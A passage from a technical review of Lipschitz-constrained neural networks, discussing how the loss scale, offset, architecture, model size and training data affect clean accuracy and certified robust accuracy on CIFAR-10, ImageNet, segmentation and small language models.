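Suppose the Lipschitz bound L is so small that all margins lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The gradient of the logistic loss with respect to the margin then has magnitude 0.62 for a misclassified image at −0.5 and 0.38 for a correctly classified image at 0.5. Two such correctly classified images together outweigh the misclassified one, so training may leave the error in place if this widens the other two margins. If L is 32 times larger and the margins grow in proportion, they become −16 and 16. The gradient magnitude is then almost 1 for the misclassified image and about one ten-millionth for a correctly classified one, so training concentrates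 on the errors.

The same formula explains why CRA collapses when L is large. Certifying a prediction at radius 36/255 requires a margin of √2 · L · 36/255, or about 0.2·L.

| Limit on L | Margin needed for a certificate at 36/255 | Push that remains at that margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.31 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 0.04 |
| 32 | 6.4 | 0.002 |
| 128 | 25.6 | 0.000000000008 |

At L = 128, an image's loss is practically zero long before its margin is large enough for a certificate, so further training does little to widen the margin.

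When L is very small, the loss is approximately log 2 − m/2, and training favours the classifier with the largest average certificate. In Béthune and colleagues' one-dimensional example, that classifier labelled at most 21 of 40 inputs correctly.

They also trained on artificial data in which 90% of each class's inputs formed a large cluster and the other 10% formed a small one. With a small limit, the network treated the small clusters as noise, but with a larger limit it fitted them.

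Results on CIFAR-10, where a network was trained on between 2% and 100% of the training images, also fit the diagnosis of underfitting. With a small limit, accuracy on training images and on new images came close together but levelled off at a low value, which is the usual sign of underfitting. With a larger limit, the network needed more training images to close the gap between the two.

Without a limit on the Lipschitz constant L, cross-entropy on separable data has no minimum, because once a network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its scores always lowers the loss. Béthune and colleagues prove that L must grow without bound as the training loss approaches zero. When they trained an unconstrained network on MNIST, the norm of its weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while accuracy on new images stayed at about 99%, so training can make a network steeper without making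 it more accurate.

### Temperature and offset

Many papers fix L at 1 and adjust the loss instead. They divide the scores by a temperature τ before computing the cross-entropy. If a network is 1-Lipschitz, its scores divided by τ have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/τ, and every function with that constant arises in this way. Training with L = 1 and τ = 1/32 therefore minimises the same loss over the same functions as training with L = 32 and no temperature. The optimiser may still take a different path, since the factor of 32 is applied once at the end and not spread over 18 layers. (Béthune and colleagues multiply by the temperature instead of dividing, so their τ plays the role of L.)

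Rescaling a network's scores after training changes neither its predictions nor its certified radii. One could therefore rescale all five CIFAR-10 networks to be 1-Lipschitz without changing their clean accuracy or CRA. The networks differ in these measures because the loss was computed on differently scaled scores during training.

A 1-Lipschitz network trained with the default temperature of 1 corresponds to the first row of the CIFAR-10 table, which is worse than the second in every respect. Béthune and colleagues partly blame this default for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy, so it matters when reading older results. With a tuned loss, their small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without residual connections, batch normalisation or dropout. That is close to the 88.55% at L = 128, where almost nothing was certified, so high accuracy under a constraint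 does not imply useful certificates.

The other common setting is the offset ξ. Training subtracts it from the score of the correct class before computing the loss, and it is not used after training. With the offset, the push at margin m becomes 1/(1 + e^(m − ξ)). At a margin of 3, the push is 0.05 without an offset and 0.5 with an offset of 3, so training keeps widening margins that it would otherwise barely widen.

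Béthune and colleagues compared cross-entropy with two other losses. The hinge loss, max(0, m₀ − m), pushes the margin m up with constant strength until it reaches a target m₀, then stops. The third loss is the hinge loss plus a constant upward push on every margin, including those above m₀. On CIFAR-10, changing the settings of any of the three losses moved the same small network along a curve from high clean accuracy to high robustness.

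### Letting confidence choose L

Chiron and colleagues propose a way to choose L without a search. It relies on calibration, the agreement between a network's confidence and its accuracy. For example, when a calibrated network gives its predicted class a probability of 80%, it is right 80% of the time. The network with L = 1 gave its predictions an average probability of about 40%, although 63% of them were correct. With L = 128, the average probability was about 94% and the accuracy was 89%. Average probability and accuracy agree at some value of L between 1 and 128.

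LiST (Lipschitz Scaling Training) sets aside 10% of the training images. After each epoch, it finds the number T that minimises the cross-entropy on those images when the scores are divided by T. T is above 1 if the network is overconfident and below 1 if it is underconfident. LiST then replaces the Lipschitz limit L with L/T. If L is 10 and T is 0.8, the next limit is 12.5. Once L has varied by less than 0.1% over 30 epochs, LiST fixes it and trains the network for another 100 epochs on all the images, including those set aside.

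On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 34.66, and starting values from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of one another. Training a network with L = 1 and using its best rescaling as the new limit does not work as a shortcut, because it gives only about 1.85. A network with L = 1 makes many errors, so it should not be very confident. Relaxing the limit makes the network more accurate, which justifies more confidence.

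Chiron and colleagues prove that a calibrated value of L exists if T varies continuously with L and is below 1 for small L and above 1 for large L. Training is not guaranteed to satisfy the continuity assumption. They leave open whether the calibrated value is unique, and note that the value depends on the architecture, the data augmentation and the optimiser.

They describe this value as a principled equilibrium between accuracy and robustness. It does give trustworthy probabilities and replace a search over L, but it is weak grounds for preferring one balance of accuracy and robustness to another. Anyone can calibrate the network with L = 4 after training by rescaling its scores, which leaves its CRA at 62.12%. Calibration therefore does not require L to be near 35. The offset makes the same point, because LiST finds a calibrated network for each offset:

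| Offset | Clean accuracy | Attacked accuracy at ε = 0.5 | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86.59% | 43.29% | 34.52% |
| 3 | 76.93% | 53.04% | 63.06% |

Both networks are well calibrated, so calibration is no basis for choosing between them. Chiron and colleagues say that their criterion does not necessarily maximise certified robustness, and they recommend using the offset to move along the curve. Compared with the network trained at L = 4 without an offset, the second network has 1.2 points less clean accuracy, 1.2 points more attacked accuracy and 0.9 points more CRA. The offset thus seems to move the network to a nearby point on much the same curve.

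Results with less data also suggest that calibration and robustness do not vary together. With 10,000 training images instead of 50,000, L settled at 15.71. Clean accuracy fell from 86.89% to 77.36%, but CRA rose from 25.78% to 37.58%. Chiron and colleagues attribute the smaller L to a simpler task. One would also expect overfitting to reduce L, since a network that has memorised a small training set is overconfident on held-out images, and LiST responds by lowering L.

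LiST without an offset has a CRA of 34.52% on CIFAR-10 in the main comparison, but the figure given for the full training set is 25.78%, although the clean accuracies differ by only 0.3 points. The first figure is a mean of three runs with a standard deviation of 1.76, so the second is about five standard deviations lower. The network trained at a fixed L of 32 had a CRA of 30.83%, between the two. CRA changes quickly with L in this range, which may make it sensitive to details of training. Whatever the cause, the discrepancy makes the main comparison poor evidence that LiST certifies more images than a fixed limit of about the same size.

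### Changing the loss at equal clean accuracy

If the loss is partly to blame for the cost of the constraint, a better loss should raise CRA without lowering clean accuracy. Losch, Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robust Models with Slack Control and Large Lipschitz Constants*, tested this. Their loss first divides the score f by the computed Lipschitz bound K, so that margins are in the same units as distances between images. For two classes with labels y = +1 and −1, it then applies cross-entropy to

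(f(x)/K − yε)/σ, with σ = ε / log((1 − p)/p).

Here ε is an offset equal to the radius one wants to certify, and σ is a temperature. The user sets σ by choosing p, called the slack. Without the offset, p is the probability assigned to class +1 when an input of that class has a score ε on the wrong side of the boundary. Such a violation is penalized less when p is larger. The effective Lipschitz constant, which includes the temperature, is 1/σ. For ε = 0.15 it is 46 at p = 0.001 and about 15 at p = 0.1, so more slack gives a smoother classifier.

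The classifier's own constant K can be in the hundreds, which is harmless because the loss divides by K. The title refers to large Lipschitz constants, but it is the larger effective constant that matters for accuracy.

Losch and colleagues retrained existing constrained networks with the new loss. They chose ε and p to keep clean accuracy at least as high as the original where possible, so improvements should appear mainly in CRA.

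| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, old → new loss | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 layers, CIFAR-10 | 77.4% → 77.6% | 59.6% → 61.4% | 24.8% → 29.1% |
| 20 layers, CIFAR-10 | 76.3% → 77.4% | 62.6% → 64.2% | 36.0% → 36.7% |
| 85 layers (CPL), CIFAR-10 | 78.5% → 78.8% | 64.4% → 65.9% | 33.0% → 38.1% |
| 85 layers (SLL), CIFAR-10 | 73.3% → 73.0% | 65.8% → 65.5% | 51.3% → 51.0% |
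| 20 layers, Tiny-ImageNet | 31.7% → 32.6% | 21.0% → 26.0% | 7.5% → 15.5% |

CPL and SLL are two kinds of 1-Lipschitz residual layer, and Tiny-ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Four of the five networks improved with the new loss. The exception was SLL, whose original loss already had similar properties. This supports the view that the gains came from the scale and offset of the loss, and that a badly adjusted loss, as well as the constraint, had worsened the other networks' results. In the 20-layer CIFAR-10 network, the effective constant rose from 5.6 to 14.7.

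The effect is clearest on artificial data with a known gap between classes. Losch and colleagues trained seven-layer networks to separate two interlocking half-moons 0.3 apart, so a perfect classifier can certify every point within a radius of 0.15. An earlier margin loss produced an overly smooth boundary and left some points uncertified or misclassified. Their new loss, with very little slack, classified and certified every point correctly. Since the data and architecture allowed a perfect result, the earlier loss caused the shortfall.

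They also varied the slack alone in the seven-layer CIFAR-10 network. As p rose from 0.01 to 0.8, clean accuracy fell from 80% to 68%, while CRA rose to a peak of 61.9% at p = 0.4 and then fell. Here too, making the network smoother beyond a certain point reduced both clean accuracy and CRA.

The choice of optimiser can also affect the trade-off between performance and the Lipschitz bound. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text. They compared AdamW, a standard optimiser, with Muon, whose updates to a weight matrix have a known maximum norm. With the usual ways of limiting weights, Muon reached lower losses at lower Lipschitz bounds. For example, two CIFAR-10 networks had the same clean accuracy of about 45%, but the bound was 15.2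 with Muon and 7,618.8 with AdamW. The Muon network also lost accuracy more slowly under attack.

A sweep over L therefore gives the trade-off for one combination of architecture, loss function and optimiser. The curve is a lower bound on what is achievable, and a better loss function can raise it. The sweep cannot show how much of the remaining trade-off is inherent in the data, because an unavoidable trade-off and a failure of training would produce the same curve.

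### Labelling every pixel

In semantic segmentation, a network assigns a class to each pixel of an image. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) trained the same architecture with and without Lipschitz constraints on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes. They chose the constrained network's temperature to maximize its accuracy.

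| Network | Pixels labelled correctly | Mean overlap per class |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 92.07% | 51.80% |
| Unconstrained | 94.41% | 64.55% |

The overlap for a class is the number of pixels that both the network and the true labelling assign to it, divided by the number that at least one of them assigns to it. The mean overlap gives every class equal weight, however few pixels it covers. It fell by almost 13 points, while pixel accuracy, the usual headline figure, fell by only 2.3. The constraint must therefore have done the most harm on small or rare classes, which have little effect on pixel accuracy.

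Massena and colleagues report that even this constrained network is too brittle for meaningful certificates. For certification they chose a temperature that gives up some accuracy. An attacker has a single perturbation for the whole image, so the certificate adds up what changing each pixel's label would require. To change n labels with certified radii r₁, …, rₙ, the perturbation must satisfy

r₁² + … + rₙ² ≤ ε².

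If every pixel has a radius of 0.001, a perturbation of size 0.1 can change at most 10,000 labels, or about 1% of a 1024 × 1024 image. The resulting network had a certified pixel accuracy of 81.80% at ε = 0.1 and 77.34% at ε = 0.17.

A perturbation of 0.1, spread evenly over an image of this size, changes each colour value by only about one seventieth of a brightness level. The guarantee is also much weaker for small objects such as people, for whom the guaranteed overlap falls from 47.37% without an attack to 3.83% at ε = 0.1. The true worst case may be less severe, because the calculation includes any change in the scores that the Lipschitz bound permits, even if no real perturbation can cause it.

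Massena and colleagues varied the temperature for a small network on a dataset of cat and dog photographs. As in classification, this traded overlap against stability. They measured stability by the size of the perturbation needed to change half of the labels.

### Language models

Newhouse and colleagues also limited the Lipschitz constants of language models, which predict the next token (a word or part of one). A transformer with a Lipschitz bound below 2 reached a loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a larger public baseline, and relaxing the bound to about 6 lowered the loss to 1.20. The constraint did not visibly worsen performance relative to the baseline, but the baseline used another optimiser and may not have been carefully tuned.

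The table shows three transformers with 145 million parameters, trained on internet text, and a highly tuned unconstrained baseline. The three transformers differ in how large the norm of each weight matrix may be.

| Limit per weight matrix | Bound on the whole network | Training tokens | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10^134 | 0.7 billion | 36.2% |
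| 16 | 10^264 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| None | None | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The constrained model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text, and its bound is far too large to certify anything. Even the bound of 10 can't be compared with L = 10 for an image classifier, because it is measured in a different norm, the largest root-mean-square size of any token's vector.

The enormous bounds are a poor guide to how steep the models are, because the slack in each layer's bound multiplies with depth. In a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest internal value in the model with the bound of 10^264 was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline. The true slope may thus be many orders of magnitude below the bound, but no one has proved a useful limit.

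The comparison also lacks an unconstrained model of the same design. To make every operation Lipschitz, Newhouse and colleagues removed the normalisation layers that usually keep transformer training stable. The modified architecture diverged when they trained it without weight limits, so the difference from the baseline reflects both the architecture and the constraint.

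## Comparisons of constrained architectures, model sizes and training data

Each sweep over L traced a curve of CRA against clean accuracy for one combination of architecture, loss and optimiser. Since 2021 researchers have proposed many constrained architectures and tested most of them on CIFAR-10, so we can see how far that curve has risen. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced a network called BRONet, collected most of the figures below. Hu and colleagues added their own network, LipNeXt, to the comparison in January 2026. All these networks were trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images.

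| Network | Year | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 2021 | 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 2022 | 27 million | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 2022 | 18 million | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 2022 | 236 million | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 2022 | 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
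| SLL | 2023 | 236 million | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 2023 | 83 million | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 2025 | 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 2026 | 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 2026 | 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

(SOC builds orthogonal convolutions with the exponential map, and LOT replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.)

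The larger LipNeXt has 10.4 points higher clean accuracy than the Cayley network, and its CRA is 11 to 12.5 points higher at each radius. Relaxing L could not have produced both gains, because beyond a certain value it raises clean accuracy only by lowering CRA. Much of the early networks' loss in accuracy was therefore avoidable.

In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert (2024) trained a small ordinary convolutional network on the same images and reached 94% clean accuracy. The shortfall relative to that network fell from about 19 points in 2021 to 9 in 2026. LipNeXt is still the newest design in the overview Brau and colleagues published in October 2026.

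### Who leads at the largest radius

AOL, from 2022, has the highest certified accuracy in the table at 108/255, 3.1 points above the smaller LipNeXt. However, its clean accuracy is about 10 points lower than that of the smaller LipNeXt, and its certified accuracy at 36/255 is more than 7 points lower.

The training loss probably explains part of this pattern. In *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023) trained SLL, which has a similar profile, with the loss designed for AOL and an offset of 1.5·√2. That offset is the margin a 1-Lipschitz network needs for a certified radius of 1.5, more than three times 108/255. They tried three offsets and found that the choice trades clean accuracy against robustness, as it did for LiST. AOL's lead may therefore reflect the trade-off set by its loss, and the table doesn't show what accuracy LipNeXt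 would certify at 108/255 with an equally demanding loss.

It is not certain that AOL leads. Araujo and colleagues report higher values for their largest SLL network than later papers do, with 65.8%, 58.4% and 51.3% at the three radii, and Losch and colleagues started from the same values in their comparison of losses. These figures would put SLL ahead of AOL at all three radii. However, Araujo and colleagues thank Kai Hu, the first author of LipNeXt, for pointing out a problem in their earlier implementation. The lower figures in later papers are probably the corrected ones, which would leave AOL ahead.

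Araujo and colleagues also attacked their largest network, and its accuracy under attack was 70.3% at 36/255 and 60.2% at 108/255. Based on their own CRA figures, loose certificates can understate robust accuracy by at most 4.5 points at 36/255 and 8.9 points at 108/255. At 36/255, the network therefore misclassified most of the images it failed to certify, either without an attack or under one.

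### Seven layers under equal conditions

The table compares whole systems rather than individual layers. The networks differ more than tenfold in size and were trained for different lengths of time with different losses. Each team also tuned its own method, often more carefully than its baselines. Hu, Leino and colleagues, whose LiResNet is discussed below, complain that most papers in this field focus on one new technique and leave the rest of the design unexplored.

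Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, removed most of these differences. They put seven kinds of layer into the same convolutional architecture and trained every network with the same loss and optimiser for 24 hours on one A100 GPU. For each combination of layer, dataset and network size, they chose the learning rate and weight decay from 16 random settings. The table gives each layer's CIFAR-10 results at whichever of the four network sizes had the highest CRA.

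| Layer | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 |
|---|---|---|
| SOC | 76.9% | 66.3% |
| CPL | 76.8% | 65.2% |
| LOT | 76.6% | 64.6% |
| SLL | 75.3% | 62.8% |
| AOL | 73.7% | 61.5% |
| BCOP | 74.6% | 61.5% |
| Cayley | 74.2% | 61.1% |

(BCOP assembles each convolution from several small orthogonal matrices.)

All seven layers are within 5.2 points of one another in CRA and within 3.2 points in clean accuracy. Layers with higher CRA also tend to have higher clean accuracy, so choosing between them involves hardly any trade-off between the two.

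The ranking differs from the one in the published results, where SLL was 2.2 points ahead of SOC at 36/255 with almost nine times as many parameters. Under equal conditions, SLL is 3.5 points behind SOC. The ranking also depends on the dataset. LOT did best on Tiny-ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette, which has larger photographs. Prach and colleagues suggest that SOC, CPL and SLL benefit from their residual form.

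Giving every network the same 24 hours of training is only one way to make a comparison fair. Larger networks complete fewer passes through the data in that time, and the second-largest size usually beat the largest. The limit did not simply favor fast methods, since SOC and LOT did well despite being relatively slow.

Two other experiments found even smaller differences between layers. Lai and colleagues replaced the convolutions in LiResNet with six other kinds, while training on additional generated images. CRA at 36/255 ranged from 76.4% to 78.3%, and clean accuracy from 85.4% to 87.2%. LOT had the lowest CRA, and it needed so much memory that its network had two of these layers, while most of the others had twelve. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2023) replaced only the fully connected layers near the output, and CRA ranged from 75.4% to 78.1%.

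On ImageNet, Lai and colleagues' BRONet had a certified accuracy 2.3 points higher than their LiResNet baseline. They attributed 1.3 points to the new loss and 0.5 each to the new orthogonal layer and a change in how the network shrinks the image.

Very small differences are weak evidence that one design is better than another. Hu and colleagues compared two activation functions that can represent exactly the same functions, and clean accuracy and CRA still differed by 0.2 points between them. BRONet's layer beat SOC by less than that in the exchange experiment, 0.1 points of CRA.

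The certificates may also not be equally sound. SOC and LOT approximate an orthogonal matrix with a finite number of steps, and Lai and colleagues warn that the resulting layers can violate the constraint. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so the validity of its Lipschitz constant depends on the arithmetic of the whole pipeline, as Brau and colleagues point out. For example, if each of 32 layers stretched distances by 0.4%, the true constant could be as high as 1.14, and radii computed with L = 1 would be up to 14% too large.

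### More classes

The remaining loss of accuracy is smallest on CIFAR-10. The table compares LipNeXt's results, again without generated images, with those of an unconstrained network that Hu, Leino and colleagues adapted to the same three datasets.

| Dataset | Classes | LipNeXt, clean accuracy | LipNeXt, CRA at 36/255 | Unconstrained, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 94% |
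| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 57.4% | 44.1% | 86% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 45.5% | 35.0% | 82% |

LipNeXt's shortfall against the unconstrained network grows from 9 points on CIFAR-10 to 29 on CIFAR-100 and 37 on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison is unfair to LipNeXt because the unconstrained network was pretrained on 940 million other photographs, but it had that advantage on all three datasets. One possible reason for the growth is that CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet have 500 training images per class, a tenth as many as CIFAR-10.

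ImageNet has 1,000 classes and much larger photographs. It had no results for deterministic Lipschitz certificates until 2023. Hu and colleagues trained LipNeXt on ImageNet twice, for radii of 36/255 and 1. A radius of 1 is the usual choice in work on randomized smoothing, which certifies a network by adding noise to its inputs.

| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Clean accuracy, trained for 36/255 | CRA at 36/255 | Clean accuracy, trained for 1 | CRA at 1 |
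|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

With the larger radius as the target, the largest LipNeXt lost 16 points of clean accuracy, and the share of images it could certify fell by nearly half. A perturbation of size 1 is still tiny. Spread evenly over a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, it changes each colour value by about two thirds of one brightness level.

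Unconstrained networks trained on the same ImageNet images routinely exceed 80% clean accuracy, and the best, which are first trained on much larger datasets, exceed 90%. LipNeXt, at 57.0%, is therefore at least 23 points behind, and its version for a radius of 1 is about 40 points behind.

Hu and colleagues report that LipNeXt improves CRA by 3 points at a radius of 36/255, compared with BRONet trained without generated images. With generated images, BRONet comes within 0.5 points of a LipNeXt that has 23 times as many parameters, though LipNeXt's clean accuracy is still 4.7 points higher. LipNeXt's improvement is much clearer at a radius of 1, but LiResNet is the only earlier constrained network in that comparison.

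### Larger networks

Adding parameters used to help constrained networks very little. LiResNet stopped improving much after about a dozen blocks, and at that size it could not fit all the CIFAR-10 training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues suspected that slack in each layer's bound compounds with depth, so that a very deep network is far smoother than its constraint requires.

LipNeXt, whose weight matrices are orthogonal, improves steadily as it gets wider. Hu and colleagues tested this on 400 ImageNet classes at a radius of 1, with the depth fixed at 32 layers.

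| Width | Parameters | Clean accuracy | CRA at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 64 million | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 2,048 | 256 million | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 4,096 | 1 billion | 51.7% | 30.0% |

Each doubling of the width quadruples the number of parameters. The second doubling raised both measures slightly more than the first did, so neither shows signs of a plateau yet.

Adding depth helps less than adding width. Increasing the middle row's network from 32 to 128 layers also brings it to a billion parameters. Hu and colleagues list this deeper network in two sweeps, with a clean accuracy of 47.5% and a CRA of 26.8% in one, and 50.1% and 28.9% in the other. They don't explain the difference. Both results are below those of the wider network in the last row, but they differ from each other by more than two points on each measure, which is more than many of the improvements that papers in this field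 report.

On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters raised its clean accuracy by 3.5 points and its CRA at 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered its CRA by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 at 108/255. Hu and colleagues attribute the drops to overfitting, in which the larger network, trained on only 50,000 images, becomes robust around those images and less so around new ones. If they are right, more training images should reverse the drops.

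### Generated images

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers generate more. They train a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, on those images and use it to produce new pictures of each class. The table shows the results for two constrained networks trained on both the original and the generated images.

| Network | Clean accuracy | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
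|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% → 87.2% | 70.6% → 78.3% | 57.2% → 67.4% | 42.5% → 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% → 88.2% | 73.2% → 79.2% | 58.8% → 68.0% | 43.3% → 54.9% |

The gain from extra images grows with the radius in both networks. LipNeXt gains 3.2 points of clean accuracy and 11.6 points of CRA at 108/255. The extra images thus improve robustness more than clean accuracy, and they let both networks overtake AOL at the largest radius without giving up clean accuracy.

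They also made a still larger network useful. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters reached 92.7% clean accuracy, with a CRA of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. This is the best constrained result on CIFAR-10, and its clean accuracy is only 1.3 points below that of Prach and Lampert's ordinary network. The comparison somewhat favours LipNeXt, since the ordinary network was small and trained without generated images, and unconstrained networks pretrained on large photograph collections exceed 99%. Still, a constrained network can now match or nearly match the clean accuracy that an ordinary network gets from CIFAR-10 alone, while certifying four fifths of the test images at 36/255. On CIFAR-100, the same network reached only 63.6% clean accuracy, with a CRA of 55.2% at 36/255.

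Hu, Leino and colleagues used LiResNet with eight additional fully connected layers to measure how the result depends on the mix of real and generated training images.

| Real to generated | CRA at 36/255, CIFAR-10 | CRA at 36/255, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 69.2% | 39.0% |
| 1 : 1 | 76.5% | 48.5% |
| 1 : 3 | 78.1% | 50.1% |
| Generated only | 75.4% | 47.6% |

Training on generated images alone gave better results than training on real images alone. The benefit of the additional layers also seems to depend on generated images. With images from an older generator, the original LiResNet reached a certified robust accuracy of 70.0% and the enlarged one 75.6%, but without any generated images the enlarged network reached only 69.2%.

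Nearly all of the gain came from a generator trained only on the ordinary training images. Outside information could have entered through a filter, which used an unconstrained network trained on 940 million photographs to discard the fifth of the generated images that looked least like their intended class. But this filter added only about 0.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.2 on CIFAR-100. The 50,000 training images therefore contain enough information for a considerably better robust classifier than direct training on them produces.

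It is less clear why the generated images help. Hu, Leino and colleagues think the images are easier to classify on average. They argue that a constrained network underfits and uses much of its capacity on outliers and images close to the boundary, and that easier images free that capacity to form a robust boundary elsewhere. Prach and Lampert reject the premise that these networks lack capacity.

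### Too little capacity or too little data

To test capacity, Prach and Lampert tried to overfit two 1-Lipschitz networks to CIFAR-10. They trained them for 3,000 epochs without the random crops and flips that usually make memorising harder, and with an offset large enough for a certified radius of 1. The simpler network, a stack of fully connected AOL layers, certified almost every training image at a radius of 1, but its results on test images were far worse at every radius. Even with the usual crops and flips, a network of CPL layers had a CRA of 93% on the training images and 62% on the test images at a radius of 36/255.

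The newer layers seem to have removed the obstacle that made the early networks of Huster and colleagues underfit. Fitting the training images robustly still takes many epochs, which may be why teams with shorter training runs continue to report underfitting. Prach and Lampert add that a network able to fit 50,000 images robustly might be too small to fit many more.

One experiment tested whether the constrained architecture itself prevents generalisation by training a 1-Lipschitz network with a loss that divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t. When t is 0, rescaling the scores does not change the loss, so the Lipschitz constraint has no effect. With this setting, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy and 0.0% certified robust accuracy (CRA). With t = 0.1, the same network reached 76.8% clean accuracy and 61.7% CRA. The architecture can therefore generalise about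 as well as an ordinary network, and it can fit the training images robustly, but no value of t achieved both.

Prach and Lampert trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 of different sizes, using more epochs for smaller subsets so that every run took the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 points of CRA at 36/255. More computation on the same images helped much less, and its effect soon levelled off. On MNIST and CIFAR-100 they saw parts of the same S-shaped curve, in which CRA stays near chance with very few images, rises steadily with each doubling, and flattens as it approaches 100%. A fully connected network did about as well as a convolutional one throughout, which is far from true in ordinary training.

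They offer a rough explanation for the steady rise. Suppose the prediction for a test image depends only on the few training images nearest to it. The chance that the nth training image is among them is proportional to 1/n. Summing 1/n from any large number to twice that number gives about 0.69, so each doubling of the training set adds about the same number of useful images.

If CRA kept rising by 5 points per doubling of the training data, going from 62% to 90% would take 5.6 doublings, or about 2.4 million images. This is optimistic, because the curve has to flatten somewhere. That rate of improvement also seems to require real photographs. Lai and colleagues added 4 million generated images to the original 50,000, more than six doublings, but BRONet gained only 7.7 points at 36/255, about what one and a half doublings would bring at that rate. Prach and Lampert also saw the gains from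 generated images shrink when they did not enlarge the network, and suggest that the quality of the images contributed. Brau and colleagues doubt that robustness can keep improving this way indefinitely.

### A problem that is easy to learn and hard to learn robustly

Tsipras and colleagues described a data distribution on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust, however much training data it has. Prach and Lampert constructed a family of problems in which a perfect robust classifier exists and the only obstacle to finding it is a lack of data.

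For a training set of 50,000 examples, the construction has 23 features. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed rule assigns a class to every combination of them. The last feature has the same sign as the class but a tiny size δ. A classifier that uses only the sign of the last feature is always right and is trivial to learn, but an attacker can erase that feature with a perturbation of size δ. The first 22 features withstand any perturbation smaller than 1, so a classifier that applied the rule to them would be perfectly accurate and robust.

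The strong features have 2²², or about 4.2 million, possible combinations, and 50,000 examples cover at most 1.2% of them. If the rule was chosen at random, the examples give no information about the remaining combinations. A classifier that cannot use the last feature can only guess on those, so its robust accuracy is at most about 50.6% on average over all rules, whatever the training method. Each additional strong feature doubles the number of examples needed.

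Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already proved a milder gap that also holds for any training method. In their setting, with normally distributed classes, one training example is enough for an accurate classifier, but an ℓ∞-robust classifier needs a number of examples that grows roughly with the square root of the number of dimensions.

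Photographs don't follow a random rule, so we can conclude little about CIFAR-10 directly from the worst case. But it does show that a robust classifier may not be learnable from the available data, even if one exists and an accurate classifier is easy to learn from the same data. A simple method that gives each image the label of its nearest training image becomes robust once that neighbour is close enough. Prach and Lampert estimated from the distances within CIFAR-10 that bringing the neighbour to a distance of about 1 would take at least 10³¹ images.

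### Faint features in CIFAR-10

To test whether CIFAR-10 contains anything like the tiny last feature, Prach and Lampert used principal component analysis to sort the 3,072 directions of image space by how much the images vary along them. They then removed some of these directions from all images and trained an ordinary network and a 1-Lipschitz network on what was left.

| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, CRA at 36/255 |
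|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

In the fourth row, directions with only 2% of the variance were enough for an ordinary network to label 85% of the test images correctly, which confirms that faint features exist. The 1-Lipschitz network certified fewer test images than a constant classifier would, because the images differ too little to allow a useful margin. The last row is close to the constructed problem, since it combines strong directions that generalise poorly with faint ones that generalise well. The ordinary network did more than twice as well there as the constrained one.

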